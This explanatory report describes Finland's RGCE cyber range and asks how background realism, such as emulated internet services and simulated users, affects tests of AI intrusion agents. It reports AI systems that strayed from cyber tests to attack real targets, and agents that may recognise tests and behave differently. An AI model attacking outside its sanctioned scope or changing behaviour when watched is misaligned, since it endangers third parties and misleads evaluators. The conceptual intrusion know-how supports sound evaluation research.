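# Finland's RGCE cyber range and whether background realism matters in tests of AI intrusion agents

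## What a cyber range is, and how its surroundings could affect a test

The Realistic Global Cyber Environment (RGCE) is a closed copy of the internet in the Finnish city of Jyväskylä. JYVSECTEC, the cyber security research, development and training centre at Jamk University of Applied Sciences, has maintained and developed it since 2011, according to Jamk's *Award-winning CyberRange soon in Canada* (2022). It runs on a private cloud with no connection to the real internet and includes model organisations and users. Finland holds its national cyber security exercises there, and Jamk's *Cyber Security*, an overview of the university's work in the field, calls the range the cornerstone of that work. The range is mainly for practice. Organisations can rehearse demanding, multi-stage attacks there without risk to real services, according to *Digital world enables continuous cyber security training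 for critical sectors* (2026), from Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency.

Jamk built RGCE for people to use. Governments and AI companies now also run AI systems against practice networks to learn whether a model can break in and move around by itself. Those networks have often been plainer than RGCE, with few or no active users. It isn't obvious whether an agent that succeeds or fails on a plain network would do the same on a busy one, and the answer depends on what "busy" means.

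### Ranges, emulation and exercise teams

A cyber range is an isolated network for practising or testing attacks and defence without touching real systems. Some things can be tried only on a range, because a manufacturer, for example, will not let an attacker loose on a working production line. *Valmistavan teollisuuden kyberuhkiin varautumiseen vahvistusta uudella harjoitusympäristöllä* (2026), from Huoltovarmuuskeskus (Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency), gives this as the reason for a new practice environment that JYVSECTEC is helping to develop. Isolation matters for another reason when AI systems are tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that AI systems asked only to complete a cyber security test had gone on to attack real targets outside it.

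Because a cyber range is isolated, a new one has no background activity, such as incoming mail or web browsing. *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016), which describes range-building software at the American research centre Lincoln Laboratory, points out that operators must generate all network conditions and activity from scratch.

Builders can reproduce a computer by emulation or by simulation. An emulated mail server is a virtual machine (a computer made of software) running a real mail program, and an attack succeeds only if it works against that program. In a simulation, a model replaces the machine. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the form simulations usually take in research on AI defenders. The defender sees the network as a list of numbers, perhaps one bit per computer to show whether anyone has detected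 a break-in there, and picks its moves from a short menu such as "scan" or "restore".

Simulation is fast and needs few resources, so it suits a system that has to practise thousands of times. The danger is artefacts, which are traces of how a test environment was made that are absent from a real network. Hicks and colleagues warned that an AI system that learns from artefacts may do very well in the simulator but behave poorly and unpredictably outside it.

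Many ranges mix the two methods. In *Cyber Ranges and Security Testbeds*, a survey of 100 publications, Yamin, Katt and Gkioulos (2019) found that hybrid ranges usually add physical equipment that is hard to emulate, such as industrial controllers. These are operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves or production lines. People in the field also use the word "simulate" loosely. In Forskning.fi's *RGCE Cyber Arena*, the Finnish research infrastructure register describes RGCE as simulating the internet, but it also says researchers may use real attacks and real malware there, and real malware needs real software to infect.

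An exercise on a range has three main teams. The red team attacks, the blue team defends, and the white team designs the scenario, sets the rules and sometimes gives hints. Yamin and colleagues also recorded a less common yellow team, whose members play ordinary users and produce legitimate traffic that both attackers and defenders can exploit. In a test of an AI attacker, the model takes the red team's place, the researchers act as the white team, and there is often no blue team.

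### Intrusions, and the agents that attempt them

Specialists divide an intrusion into stages, but the number of stages varies. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a sequence that begins with reconnaissance and the preparation of malware and continues through exploitation and installation. Three stages are enough to follow the tests of AI systems: entry, movement between machines, and the goal. The intruder first gets into one machine, for example with a stolen password or through a flaw in a web server. That machine is rarely the one the intruder wants, so the intruder looks for neighbouring computers, collects logins, and uses each captured machine to reach another. The goal might be to copy data out, take over the whole network or stop a pump.

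An AI intrusion agent is a language model with tools that tries to break into computer networks with little or no human help. Its tools distinguish it from a chatbot that gives advice about hacking. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) described the general design in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* as a model with some form of memory, access to software, and a continuous loop of planning, acting and reflecting. In an intrusion, the agent might scan the network, read the result, choose a machine, try a password, read the error message and try something else, hundreds of times.

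Researchers first tested models on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player must find a hidden string of text on a vulnerable server. These are easy to mark because the player either finds the string or does not. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's move to ranges, Ghanem (2025) said that in these challenges every machine can usually see every other, there are few false trails, and there is hardly ever monitoring that the player must avoid. Much of a real intrusion is exploration, which puzzle designers cut because human players would find it boring. Ghanem thought an agent's bottlenecks probably lay in that exploration.

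The puzzles have also become too easy for AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding agent challenges that people had struggled to solve even with a chatbot's help, and it solved each one in under an hour. Ranges are harder. The Last Ones, a range described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is an office network where the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

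Governments want such tests because they need to know what attackers could do with a new model, ideally before its release. Ghanem expected the results to inform regulation and advice to network defenders. Developers also have their own thresholds to check. Isolated puzzles cannot establish, for example, whether a model meets one of OpenAI's criteria for its "Critical" category in cyber security, which is that the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

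### Five layers of realism

A range can be realistic in one respect and crude in another. Hicks and colleagues separated the realism of the network and its computers from the realism of the users and threats on it. For judging an attacker's test a finer division helps:

1. The network between organisations: the internet providers, routers and addresses that carry traffic from one organisation to another.
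2. Public services: websites, webmail and the directory that turns website names into numeric addresses. In its *Cyber Ranges*, the American standards agency NIST counts replicated web pages and email as part of a range's "Internet level".
3. The organisations' own systems: file servers, staff accounts, firewalls, business software and, in a factory or waterworks, operational technology.
4. Users and their traffic: people who write documents, send mail and click on links, or a traffic generator, which is software that produces network traffic in their place.
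5. Active defenders: people or programs that watch the network during the test and respond to the attacker.

Background realism is how closely a test network reproduces what surrounds an attack, and it takes in everything on this list except the active defenders. (The machines that the agent has to break through are not background either, but the printers and laptops around them are.)

Active defenders are opponents, not part of the background. A defender who spots the agent can lock its stolen account or disconnect its machine, while a website or a virtual office worker behaves the same way whoever is on the network. People who ask for "more realistic" tests may want either a better background or active defenders. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it could not say for sure whether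 the model could attack well-defended systems. Emulated web traffic would not have filled that gap. Sperisen and colleagues also called for active defenders in future tests, but added that such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. If a test adds users and defenders together and the agent fails, nobody can tell which of them stopped it.

### Four ways the background could change a result

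Suppose an invented firm has eight architects and a receptionist. An agent starts with access to the receptionist's laptop and has to copy a folder of competition drawings from the file server. In the bare version of this network, the laptop and the server are the only machines, and the server has an old flaw that the agent can exploit. The lively version has the same flaw but adds the architects' eight laptops, a mail server, a printer, and software that simulates the staff's activity through the working day.

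The lively office gives the agent more to search through. A scan now finds eleven neighbours instead of one. The drawings sit among years of other projects, and an abandoned copy of the firm's website looks promising but is no use to the agent. Reading all this uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model takes in and produces. AISI stopped its range attempts at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still improving, so a few long detours could plausibly turn a success into a failure under a fixed budget. With no cap, they might only make the success more expensive.

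Users also create openings for an attacker. Suppose one of the architects logged in to the receptionist's laptop to fix the printer, and the laptop stored the architect's login. An agent that finds the login can open the drawings under the architect's name without needing the flaw in the server. Braje noted that virtual users who operate real applications can also click on malicious links and download compromised files, which gives an attacker footholds on their machines for further attacks. Replayed recordings of traffic put data on the network but create none of these openings, so two ranges with equally heavy traffic may offer an intruder very different chances.

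If the firm hires someone to watch the network, ordinary activity can both hide the agent and expose it. Neither effect matters when nobody is watching. Braje noted that detection tools have a much harder time picking out malicious traffic amid normal traffic, and that they often raise false alarms over the normal traffic. But if the architects usually open thirty files a day, the watcher can tell that an account copying four thousand at three in the morning is unusual, and an architect whose account behaves oddly may report it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well the agent blends in, which seems to be a separate skill from breaking in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular, the OpenAI model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion.

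Finally, the network may contain clues that it is artificial. In the bare office, the absence of any architects is one such clue. The lively office removes it but may add others. For example, Lincoln Laboratory's software creates user accounts and mailboxes in bulk before an exercise, and nine staff accounts created in the same minute would look odd in a real firm. An agent that notices such clues may show evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It might then hold back, or it might reason that a test must have a solution and search for the planted flaw more persistently than would be warranted on a real network. The warning from Hicks and colleagues about artefacts concerned defenders trained by trial and error in simulators, so it applies to language models on emulated networks only by analogy.

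A more realistic range is not necessarily harder. Extra searching makes the task harder, a stored login makes it easier, and a watched crowd or a suspicious detail could do either. In the architects' office, the agent could well finish sooner in the lively version if it found the stored login before getting lost in the old website.

The effect of the surroundings also depends on how well the agent does on a bare network. If it fails there, a careless user could be enough to let it succeed. If it always succeeds there, openings can only save it time and money, while the effects that make the task harder can still lower its success rate. The strongest models are now close to always succeeding. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is a company network with no deliberately planted way to break in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12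 runs with its safeguards off (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

The clearest evidence of how large each effect is would come from running the same agent on the same network and changing one layer at a time. Hicks and colleagues recommended a similar approach to people who train AI defenders, suggesting that they start with a minimal version of the problem and systematically add the realism back. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compares runs with and without simulated users in this way, but the AI systems under test were defending the network.

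## The emulated internet and organisations inside RGCE

RGCE contains an emulated internet as well as the organisations connected to it, so an attacker can start outside the victim's network and look for a way in. Many other cyber ranges reproduce only one organisation's network, up to its firewall.

Most of the public technical detail dates from 2015. *Analysis of Approaches to Internet Traffic Generation for Cyber Security Research* (Kokkonen, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 2015) briefly describes the range, then the software that supplies its user traffic. Vatanen's *Requirements for technical environment of cyber security exercises* (2015), a master's thesis that JYVSECTEC commissioned, lists 35 features that an exercise environment should have. Vatanen drew them from the research literature and from experience of running exercises. The list covers exercise environments in general, so RGCE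 may never have had some features that appear only in the thesis. But Vatanen was a chief specialist at Jamk by 2025, so the list is probably a fair guide to what the builders wanted.

### Providers, routes and names

The real internet consists of thousands of separate networks that pass traffic to one another. Tier 1 providers are at the top and can reach every other network without paying anyone to carry their traffic. Kokkonen and colleagues wrote that RGCE has the whole chain, from tier 1 providers through small local ones to individual home and company connections. They also wrote that it contains most of the services on the real internet, but they gave no list, so it is hard to know how literally to take this.

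Providers tell each other which addresses they can reach using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Vatanen wanted exercise environments to run BGP on routers that follow the published standard, with the providers' real identification numbers and real public addresses. Exercises could then include attacks on routing. An attacker who falsely announces a route to the victim's addresses can divert the victim's traffic to a router the attacker controls, read it and send it on. Such diversions have happened on the real internet, sometimes by mistake.

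To find a website's numeric address, a computer queries a root server, which points to the server for an ending such as .fi, which points to the organisation's own name server. Vatanen called for the same hierarchy inside an exercise environment, spread across several providers, along with time servers to keep the clocks synchronised. The evidence that RGCE has these servers is indirect. By 2015 Kokkonen and colleagues had written software to send name and time requests there, which would make little sense without servers to answer them.

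Certificates are harder to copy. A browser accepts a website as genuine if an authority it already trusts has signed the site's certificate, and no real authority should sign one for an imitation of someone else's site. Vatanen's solution was to give the range its own root authority, whose certificate the organisers install on every machine in advance. Browsers inside the range then show no warning, although anyone who compared a site's certificate with the genuine one would find a different signature.

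Vatanen's list of public services is long, partly because attackers use so many of them. Some real malware has received commands through Twitter, so the range needs a social media site. It needs an advertising network because criminals spread malware through adverts on legitimate pages. The list also includes cloud storage, underground forums, and news sites that organisers can use to put the victim's managers under media pressure. Kokkonen and colleagues confirmed only that RGCE had "various web services". An AI agent might use such sites, for example to find a manager's name for a convincing email, but only if they contain believable content.

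Vatanen deliberately gave up realism in one respect, connection speed. Links should be slower than real ones so that a flood of traffic can overwhelm a victim without the range having to carry the volume of a real attack.

### Real addresses without the real internet

Every public internet address belongs to a block that a particular organisation holds, and databases record roughly where each block is used. Security tools consult these databases to label a connection as coming from, say, Portugal. A laboratory with a route to the real internet cannot safely use Portuguese addresses, because replies might leave the laboratory and go to the addresses' real owner. It would normally use addresses reserved for private networks, which have no location.

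RGCE has no such route, so its builders can give a machine in Jyväskylä an address from anywhere. According to Kokkonen and colleagues, this is why the location data can be accurate for every address in the range. An attacker and a defender in the same building can appear to be on different continents, and an ordinary security product will report the attack as foreign.

Kokkonen and colleagues went further and wrote that any device in RGCE would assume it was on the real internet. Correct addresses are not enough to establish that, because travel times, for example, could reveal the emulation. A message from Finland to Brazil and back normally takes a couple of tenths of a second, while two machines in one data centre can exchange messages in under a thousandth of a second. Builders can add the missing delay, but Jamk does not appear to have published whether RGCE does this.

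Geography could affect an AI agent's result even if nobody is monitoring the network. A hospital might set its firewall to block all foreign connections to the staff login page. An agent connecting from abroad would then have to work out why it was getting no answer, take over a device in Finland, such as a badly secured home router, and attack from there. A range without foreign providers and home connections cannot test whether the agent would manage this.

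### Live malware, and the openings in an isolated range

Some malware copies itself from machine to machine, so an exercise on a connected network could infect strangers' machines. The law is another reason for isolation. Vatanen cited Finland's criminal code, which can make it an offence to possess harmful software in order to cause damage. The government's bill excluded possession for academic or scientific use.

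But isolation can stop malware from working. Many kinds wait for instructions from a server the attacker controls, and a bare isolated network has no such server. Vatanen therefore asked for several ways for attackers to send commands, including through web traffic, name lookups and social media. The list also includes ready-made botnets, which are groups of infected computers that one attacker controls.

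An isolated range still needs some outside connections. Security products depend on updates from their manufacturers, participants want to bring their own tools, and some people join remotely. Jamk's *CyberSec4Europe, Flagship 1 Cyber Security Exercise, 1/2021* describes an exercise in which all 36 participants took part online because of the pandemic. Vatanen proposed controlled "airlocks" for updates and files, and wanted files to be transferred without an ordinary network connection so that nothing could leak out.

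An AI agent would probably need an opening too, because the strongest models run in their developers' data centres. Every decision would have to come in from outside, and the results of the agent's actions would have to go back out. AI systems have already strayed from tests onto real targets, so the organisers would have to restrict that link to the model's own messages.

Vatanen also wanted the range to have its own update servers, which would let organisers decide which flaws remained open. If a software company fixed a flaw in April but the range offers updates only up to March, the defenders cannot install the fix, and the red team can use the flaw as if it were a "zero-day", a flaw for which no fix exists. This works well for training defenders, and the organisers do not need to know any secret flaws. It is a weaker test of an AI attacker, because the model may have learned about the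 flaw from public reports, whereas it would have to discover a real zero-day for itself.

### The organisations, including a hospital and a waterworks

According to Jamk's *National cyber security exercise strengthened the competence of municipal and logistics operators* (2026), RGCE models "several dozen scoped operating environments" from sectors that matter to Finnish society. "Scoped" presumably means that each environment covers selected systems instead of a whole organisation. Jamk adapts the environments to its customers. Jamk (2022) reported that it modelled the systems and services of each organisation that took part in a 2022 health exercise, and Jamk (2023) described modelling participants' technology the following year.

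According to Vatanen's thesis, such an environment might contain a staff directory, file servers and internal websites, along with outward-facing email and a public website. The defenders would have firewalls, backups, central log storage and intrusion detection software. Vatanen suggested storing whole organisations as virtual machine templates that operators can copy and alter. The environment should also accept physical devices. In RGCE, operators can control the organisations and their artificial users from a central system, according to Forskning.fi.

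The health environment is one of the better documented in RGCE. Jamk's *Resilience of Healthcare was tested in a National Cyber Exercise* (2025) describes an exercise in which attackers targeted patient record systems, hospital pharmacies and home care systems, all modelled in RGCE. Such systems depend on each other in a real hospital, where a pharmacist needs to see a prescription, for example, and a nurse on a home visit needs the patient's record.

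Jamk does not say whether these were copies of the products that hospitals use or imitations made for the exercise. Vatanen allowed for both, depending on the aim. An imitation may be good enough for defenders, who mostly need to see that the pharmacy has stopped working and decide what to do. An intruder looks for flaws in the software, and an imitation does not have the real product's flaws. A hospital that is realistic for the blue team could therefore be quite unrealistic for an AI agent on the red team.

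Vatanen's thesis points out that real organisations try to leave as few vulnerabilities as possible, while an exercise environment needs some known ones so that the planned attacks will work. An agent that broke into a hospital emulated this way would have shown that it could find and use planted flaws amid a realistic background, but that would be weaker evidence that it could break into a well-maintained real hospital.

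The waterworks is RGCE's clearest example of operational technology. Jamk's *Cyber defence of water services strengthened in an exercise in Jyväskylä* (2025) lists surface water plants, water towers, booster stations, wastewater pumping stations, treatment plants and the meters connected to them. The waterworks goes beyond the 2015 list, since Vatanen had left industrial control systems to later research.

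Jamk says that the waterworks simulates real water systems "authentically", but it has not published how the pumps and controllers work. The system could use physical controllers, real control software on virtual machines, or a simple display that the organisers change by hand. Jamk's account mentions "targeted interventions" that disrupted the water supply, which could describe any of these. Defenders could practise just as well on a staged failure, but a test that asks an agent to stop a pump only works if the agent's commands can stop it.

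The National Emergency Supply Agency reported in June 2026 that a four-year project, which it co-funded, had expanded RGCE for the logistics, water and financial sectors. One of the agency's specialists called the result technically authentic, but the agency supported this with participants' feedback rather than a technical comparison.

### A connection from Portugal to the hospital

In a hypothetical example, an attacker in Jyväskylä poses as a home internet customer in Portugal and wants to reach the hospital's home care system. The providers, home connection and Portuguese location follow the description by Kokkonen and colleagues, and the hospital systems are among those Jamk modelled. The name servers, certificate and firewall come from Vatanen's requirements, so their details may differ in RGCE.

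1. The attacker's machine has an address from a Portuguese provider's real block. It looks up the hospital's name, going from the emulated root server to the .fi server and then to the hospital's own name server. A recording at this point would show the name that the attacker looked up.
2. The connection travels from the small Portuguese provider to a tier 1 provider and on to the hospital's provider in Finland. A recording between two providers would show both addresses, the time and the amount of data. If the connection is encrypted, it would not show the contents.
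3. The hospital's firewall checks the connection against its rules. Its location database gives Portugal as the origin, and its log can show whether the firewall let the connection through.
4. The home care web server answers with a certificate from the range's own authority. Because the server decrypts the traffic, its log can show which pages the attacker opened and how many logins failed.
5. If the attacker takes over the web server, the next connection runs inside the hospital, perhaps to the patient records or the pharmacy. It never crosses a provider's network, so the organisers would need to record it inside the hospital.

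According to Forskning.fi, researchers can capture RGCE's traffic at the appropriate network layers, though the site does not list the capture points. In a test of an AI agent, recordings from several points would let researchers check what the agent did without relying on its own account.

Many tests skip most of this route. An agent that starts on a staff laptop begins at the fifth step, and the emulated providers barely affect it until it tries to send out stolen records. RGCE's internet would matter most in a test where the agent starts with only the hospital's name.

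### The case for a "cyber arena"

In *Comprehensive cyber arena; the next generation cyber range*, Karjalainen and Kokkonen (2020) argued that the term "cyber range" had become too loose because it covered everything from a single laboratory server to a virtual internet. They proposed "cyber arena" for the most complete platforms. Karjalainen's doctoral dissertation, *Pedagogical Basis of Live Cybersecurity Exercises* (2021), reprints the paper in full.

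The paper distinguishes four kinds of range. The first models a single organisation, and the second models two or more that depend on each other. The third adds the internet and the cloud services the organisations use, and the fourth focuses on the internet and its services. An arena combines all four.

Karjalainen and Kokkonen made their case on educational grounds, arguing that people learn skills best in surroundings like those where they will use them, and that the hardest thing to learn about cyber security is how the effects of an attack spread between organisations. An attack on an electricity company can disrupt healthcare, and students cannot see this on a range that contains only a hospital.

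They set eight requirements for an arena:

- It reflects the complexity of the real world and the dependencies within it.
- It is isolated and centrally controlled.
- It has an internet with the usual services, including the anonymous Tor network.
- It generates traffic from users and applications.
- It supports both real and simulated attacks.
- It contains varied organisations, with office systems and operational technology.
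- It lets students work together, and it can link up with other training platforms.
- It has tools for planning, running, monitoring and analysing exercises.

Vatanen's thesis already contained much of this, but the requirement for operational technology and the link to other platforms were new. Under the fifth requirement, the organisers may simulate the knock-on effects of an attack without carrying out the attack, so they could stage a failure at the waterworks.

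The new term, "arena", is less convincing than the argument behind it. The European Cyber Security Organisation's *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025) repeats a definition of "cyber range" that already includes attacks, users and their activities, and outside internet services, so by that definition an arena is a cyber range with all its parts.

Many ranges lack those parts. When Jamk surveyed European ranges, it found many that model industry-specific systems but few that model realistic use of the internet. The finding favours Jamk, which runs one of those few. Even Jamk doesn't always use the name, and its news in 2026 still calls RGCE a cyber range.

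### Size and accuracy

RGCE had more than 6,000 virtual machines in 2021, according to Jamk. The range has grown since then, but Jamk does not appear to have published a newer total or said how many of the machines emulate the internet and how many belong to the organisations. There are no public figures for the number of providers or web services either.

Even so, the total gives a rough upper limit on the size of the organisations. If all 6,000 machines had belonged to three dozen organisations, with none left over for the internet, each organisation would have had fewer than 170 on average. A large real hospital can have thousands of computers. Vatanen thought a smaller version with the right counterparts was enough for training, but an AI agent could have much less to search there than in a real hospital.

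Little is public about RGCE's equipment. Jamk has not published the number or type of servers behind the range's private cloud. Ixia, an American maker of network testing equipment, published an advertising case study about the range. It shows that JYVSECTEC used Ixia's BreakingPoint product but is weak evidence for anything more.

Jamk does not appear to have published any test of how closely RGCE matches a real network. Such a test could compare RGCE's response times and traffic with those of real organisations, or ask experts to tell recordings of the two apart. The published measurements concern learning. Karjalainen asked students to rate their own knowledge before and after an exercise on RGCE. Of the 53 who started the questionnaire, 21 finished it, and their answers suggested significant learning on 36 of 44 questions. The students may well have learned a lot, but they might also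 have done so on a less realistic network.

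## How RGCE generates the traffic of absent users

The isolation that contains malware in RGCE also keeps out ordinary users. Patients, staff and search engines visit a real hospital's website all day, but a hospital website in RGCE receives no visits unless the organisers supply them, so its first visitor is probably the attacker. Kokkonen and colleagues called this lack of traffic the basic problem to solve before anyone could use the range efficiently for exercises or research, because real defenders have to find attacks among normal traffic.

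Repetitive background traffic makes an exercise only slightly harder than no background traffic. Defer (2023) pointed out in *Generating realistic background traffic Using GHOSTS framework* that trainees soon learn to recognise such traffic. They then ignore it and look at what is left.

Organisers can have a yellow team play the users. Sonets (2016) worked on a cyber defence exercise with such a team and tried to automate parts of the team's job because it took so much manual labour. Jamk wrote a traffic generator instead.

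### What the generator had to do

Kokkonen and colleagues set nine requirements for the traffic, four of which concern realism. The traffic had to follow the rules of its protocol (an agreed format for messages, such as HTTP for web pages). It had to make sense at several levels, from the addresses on each packet up to the web request inside. It could not be a replay of an earlier recording, and it had to be as hard as possible for people or machines to tell from real traffic.

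To suit RGCE, the software also had to be able to send traffic from anywhere in the range, so that the traffic's apparent location would be right, and it had to work with ordinary, unmodified servers. To make exercises easier to run, it had to let an operator start a large volume of traffic from a single place, then keep running for long periods and recover from most errors by itself. Finally, it had to produce attacks as well as normal traffic.

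Many traffic generators already existed, but most were built to put a repeatable load on a network, with the right statistical pattern of packet sizes and timings. Jamk cared more about what the messages contained, since a defender might open one.

### Random packets, recordings and simulated clients

The simplest generator fills packets with random data and sends them. A single machine can make its packets appear to come from every computer in a university by forging the sender's address. This is a good way to test how much traffic a network can carry, but a defender who opens one of the packets will find gibberish, and a web server cannot answer it.

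A replay uses a recording of real traffic, so the contents make sense. Two machines resend the recorded messages, one as the client (the user's computer) and the other as the server. Both send only what was recorded, so the server cannot be an ordinary web server. The traffic also repeats unless the recording is very long.

Lost packets cause a subtler problem. Web pages have traditionally travelled over TCP, a protocol that notices when a packet goes missing and sends it again. Other traffic, including most name lookups, uses UDP, which does not. To stay in step when a UDP packet may vanish, the two machines in a replay need a side channel to report what they have sent and received. Suppose they are replaying a name lookup while somebody watches the connection close to the server:

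1. The client signals over the side channel that it is about to send, then sends its question. The observer sees the question.
2. The server confirms over the side channel that the question arrived, then sends the recorded answer. The observer sees the answer.
3. A router further along the route drops the answer.
4. The client reports over the side channel that nothing has arrived, and the server sends the answer again. The observer sees a second, identical answer, although nobody has asked a second time.

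A real computer that received no answer would normally repeat its request, so an observer who knows the protocol can tell that the traffic is fake when no repeat follows. Kokkonen and colleagues considered programming the replay software to handle losses as each protocol does, but that would take considerable effort and the result would start to resemble a real client.

Jamk chose to simulate clients from the start. A simulated client makes its own requests to any ordinary server and deals with whatever comes back, so it doesn't need the server's responses to match a recording. However, each protocol needs its own module, and the operator has less control over the exact size and timing of packets. In 2015 Jamk also planned to add replays for TCP traffic, which avoids the problem with lost packets.

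### A tree of bots

The program runs on many machines, or nodes, which form a tree. An operator uses a web page to give orders from the control node at the top. Relay nodes pass the orders down, and a relay can have other relays beneath it, so the tree can be as deep as the operator likes. The nodes at the ends of the branches each run one or more bots, and each bot produces one type of traffic. Status reports and errors travel back up the tree to the operator.

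Kokkonen and colleagues called this design an "opt-in botnet". It suits RGCE because organisers can place traffic-producing nodes behind many different internet providers and still control them all from one screen.

By 2015 the program had bots for web browsing, email, name lookups, file transfers, chat and remote logins, among other things. It could generate both background traffic and the attacks hidden in it. Of the five web bots, only one behaved like an ordinary visitor. Two tied up a server by sending it requests extremely slowly, one tried to log in over and over, and one repeated the same request continuously.

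The ordinary visitor, HTTPBot, works as follows:

1. It downloads a page from a web server.
2. It downloads the images, scripts and style sheets that the page refers to, as a browser would.
3. It searches the page for links to other pages, on the same site or elsewhere.
4. It picks a link at random and starts again with the new page.

In a server's log, HTTPBot would look much like a person with a browser, at least for a page or two. Over a longer visit, the two might be easier to tell apart, because people don't choose links at random. A patient who wants a hospital's opening hours, for example, finds them and leaves. The requirements called for requests "at human-like intervals", but Jamk did not publish how long HTTPBot stays on a page or how that time is set.

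HTTPBot also gives an intruder very little to exploit. Nothing in its published description suggests that it writes documents or has a staff account whose password someone could steal. HTTPBot traffic on the hospital's public website would make almost no difference to an AI agent already inside the hospital's network. It could matter if the agent were attacking the website from outside while somebody watched the logs.

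### Tests of scale and timing

To evaluate the program, Kokkonen and colleagues set up a web server with a page of text and pictures that linked to 30 other pages. They had HTTPBots browse it from 5, 25 and then 125 traffic-producing nodes. They ran this test on three networks: within a single machine, on a local network at Jamk, and over the real internet between Finland and the Netherlands. They recorded each run for 30 minutes at both the client and the server.

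They measured the share of packets lost, the average gap between packets from the same sender in a conversation, and the amount of data per second. They concluded that the program scaled well, produced a significant amount of traffic and behaved as expected on all three networks. Jamk had also tried the software in national exercises organised by the Finnish Defence Forces, so it was probably reliable enough for practical use.

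These were sensible tests of whether the software worked, but they did not test whether the traffic looked real. Packet loss, for example, reflects the network more than the visitor. And 125 nodes browsing 31 pages at random for half an hour may not closely resemble the visitors to any real website. Kokkonen and colleagues could have tested realism directly by mixing recordings of HTTPBots with recordings of people and asking analysts, or a trained program, to separate them. They concluded that the software met their requirements, one of which was that people and machines should struggle to tell its traffic from real traffic, but they published no such test.

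They found that a bot flooding a target could fill its node's connection and block the operator's orders, so they recommended a separate connection for control. A bot that used too much processor time could also cut its node off, so they suggested capping the most demanding bots, for example at 5,000 packets per second each.

That cap still allows a fairly large attack. If each of the 125 nodes ran one such bot at 5,000 packets per second, together they would send 625,000 packets per second. With packets of 60 bytes (480 bits), roughly the size of a request to open a connection, the total would be 300 megabits per second. That is three times the capacity of a 100-megabit connection but less than a third of the capacity of a gigabit one. It would be more than enough to fill the deliberately slow links that Vatanen recommended for exercises.

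Tools that only generate packets can be much faster. *Tools for Network Traffic Generation* (Swann, Rose and colleagues, 2020) tested three of them on a virtual machine with two processors. The slowest, Genesids, averaged about 11,000 packets per second. The fastest, Ostinato, averaged about 127,000, as many as 25 of Jamk's capped bots would send together. But Ostinato does not track connections, so it cannot browse a website as HTTPBot does.

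### Using the traffic to train a detector

According to Kokkonen and colleagues, an early version of the generator also supplied traffic for research, including *Analysis of HTTP requests for anomaly detection of web attacks* (2014), by Zolotukhin, Hämäläinen, Kokkonen and Siltanen. An anomaly detector learns what normal requests to a web server look like and raises an alarm when a request is too different, so it does not need a list of known attacks.

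A closed range is convenient for this kind of research because the researchers launch the attacks themselves, so they know which requests the detector should catch. In a recording from a real company, they would have to work out which requests were malicious and might miss some.

But "normal" then means whatever the generator does. If HTTPBot's requests are more regular than people's, an attack will stand out more than it would on a real website, and the detector will look better than it is. Something like this happened with widely used American test data from 1998 and 1999. The four people who wrote the 2014 study also worked on the paper about the generator, so they could easily get suitable traffic, but a good result would still need checking against requests from real visitors.

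### RGCE's users since 2015

According to Ixia, JYVSECTEC's in-house tools could not generate complex sessions with many users, so JYVSECTEC adopted BreakingPoint, which simulates application traffic as well as attacks. Ixia was advertising BreakingPoint, but its claim is plausible because each of the 2015 bots produced only one type of traffic.

Jamk was still working on the problem in 2020, when Suni and Kontio published *Adding realism to cyber security exercises*, a piece for a general audience about populating RGCE. The software behind RGCE's simulated users is not named on Forskning.fi. Jamk may have kept the tree of bots, rebuilt it or replaced it, so it is best not to assume that RGCE still uses the 2015 program.

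### Software that uses a computer like an employee

Other developers have moved from imitating a user's traffic to imitating what the user does at the computer, which produces network traffic as a by-product. A well-documented example is GHOSTS, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU SEI) in the United States. *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that runs on each simulated employee's computer and operates the software already there. It opens the real browser and clicks on links, writes and saves documents and spreadsheets, types commands, and emails other simulated employees. It can also do nothing for a while.

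HTTPBot imitates a browser, while GHOSTS uses a real one because Updyke and colleagues thought human players would notice any shortcut. The difference is even greater for an intruder who gets into the computer, because the simulated employee in GHOSTS has left documents and emails there to read and steal.

The intruder could also find GHOSTS itself, because it runs on the machine and keeps contacting a control server. In the exercises that Updyke and colleagues reported, about 100 simulated employees carried out 1.65 million actions, and the system logged 3.7 million polling events, in which the programs fetched new instructions or sent back results. Updyke and colleagues wanted to hide this kind of control activity from the players, but an AI agent with full control of a computer can usually list the programs running on it. At Airbus, Dey, Costé and colleagues (2021, *Simulation réaliste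 d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range*) instead used software that controls each workstation from outside, which should leave fewer traces for an intruder to find.

GHOSTS was meant to be so realistic that participants could not tell simulated employees from people. The evidence in 2018 that it met this goal was a survey after three exercises, in which participants rated the realism highly. Only 22 of the 62 participants answered, and they rated the exercise as a whole and were not asked to pick out the simulated employees.

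### Telling simulated users from people

Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025), in *PHASE*, ran the kind of test missing in 2015, though on a different simulator. Over three academic terms, they logged connections on a university network in Virginia, including when each took place and how much data it carried, but not its contents. They then trained neural networks to tell people's desktops and laptops from devices such as printers, servers and thermostats, based on a day of activity. The neural networks were right more than 90% of the time.

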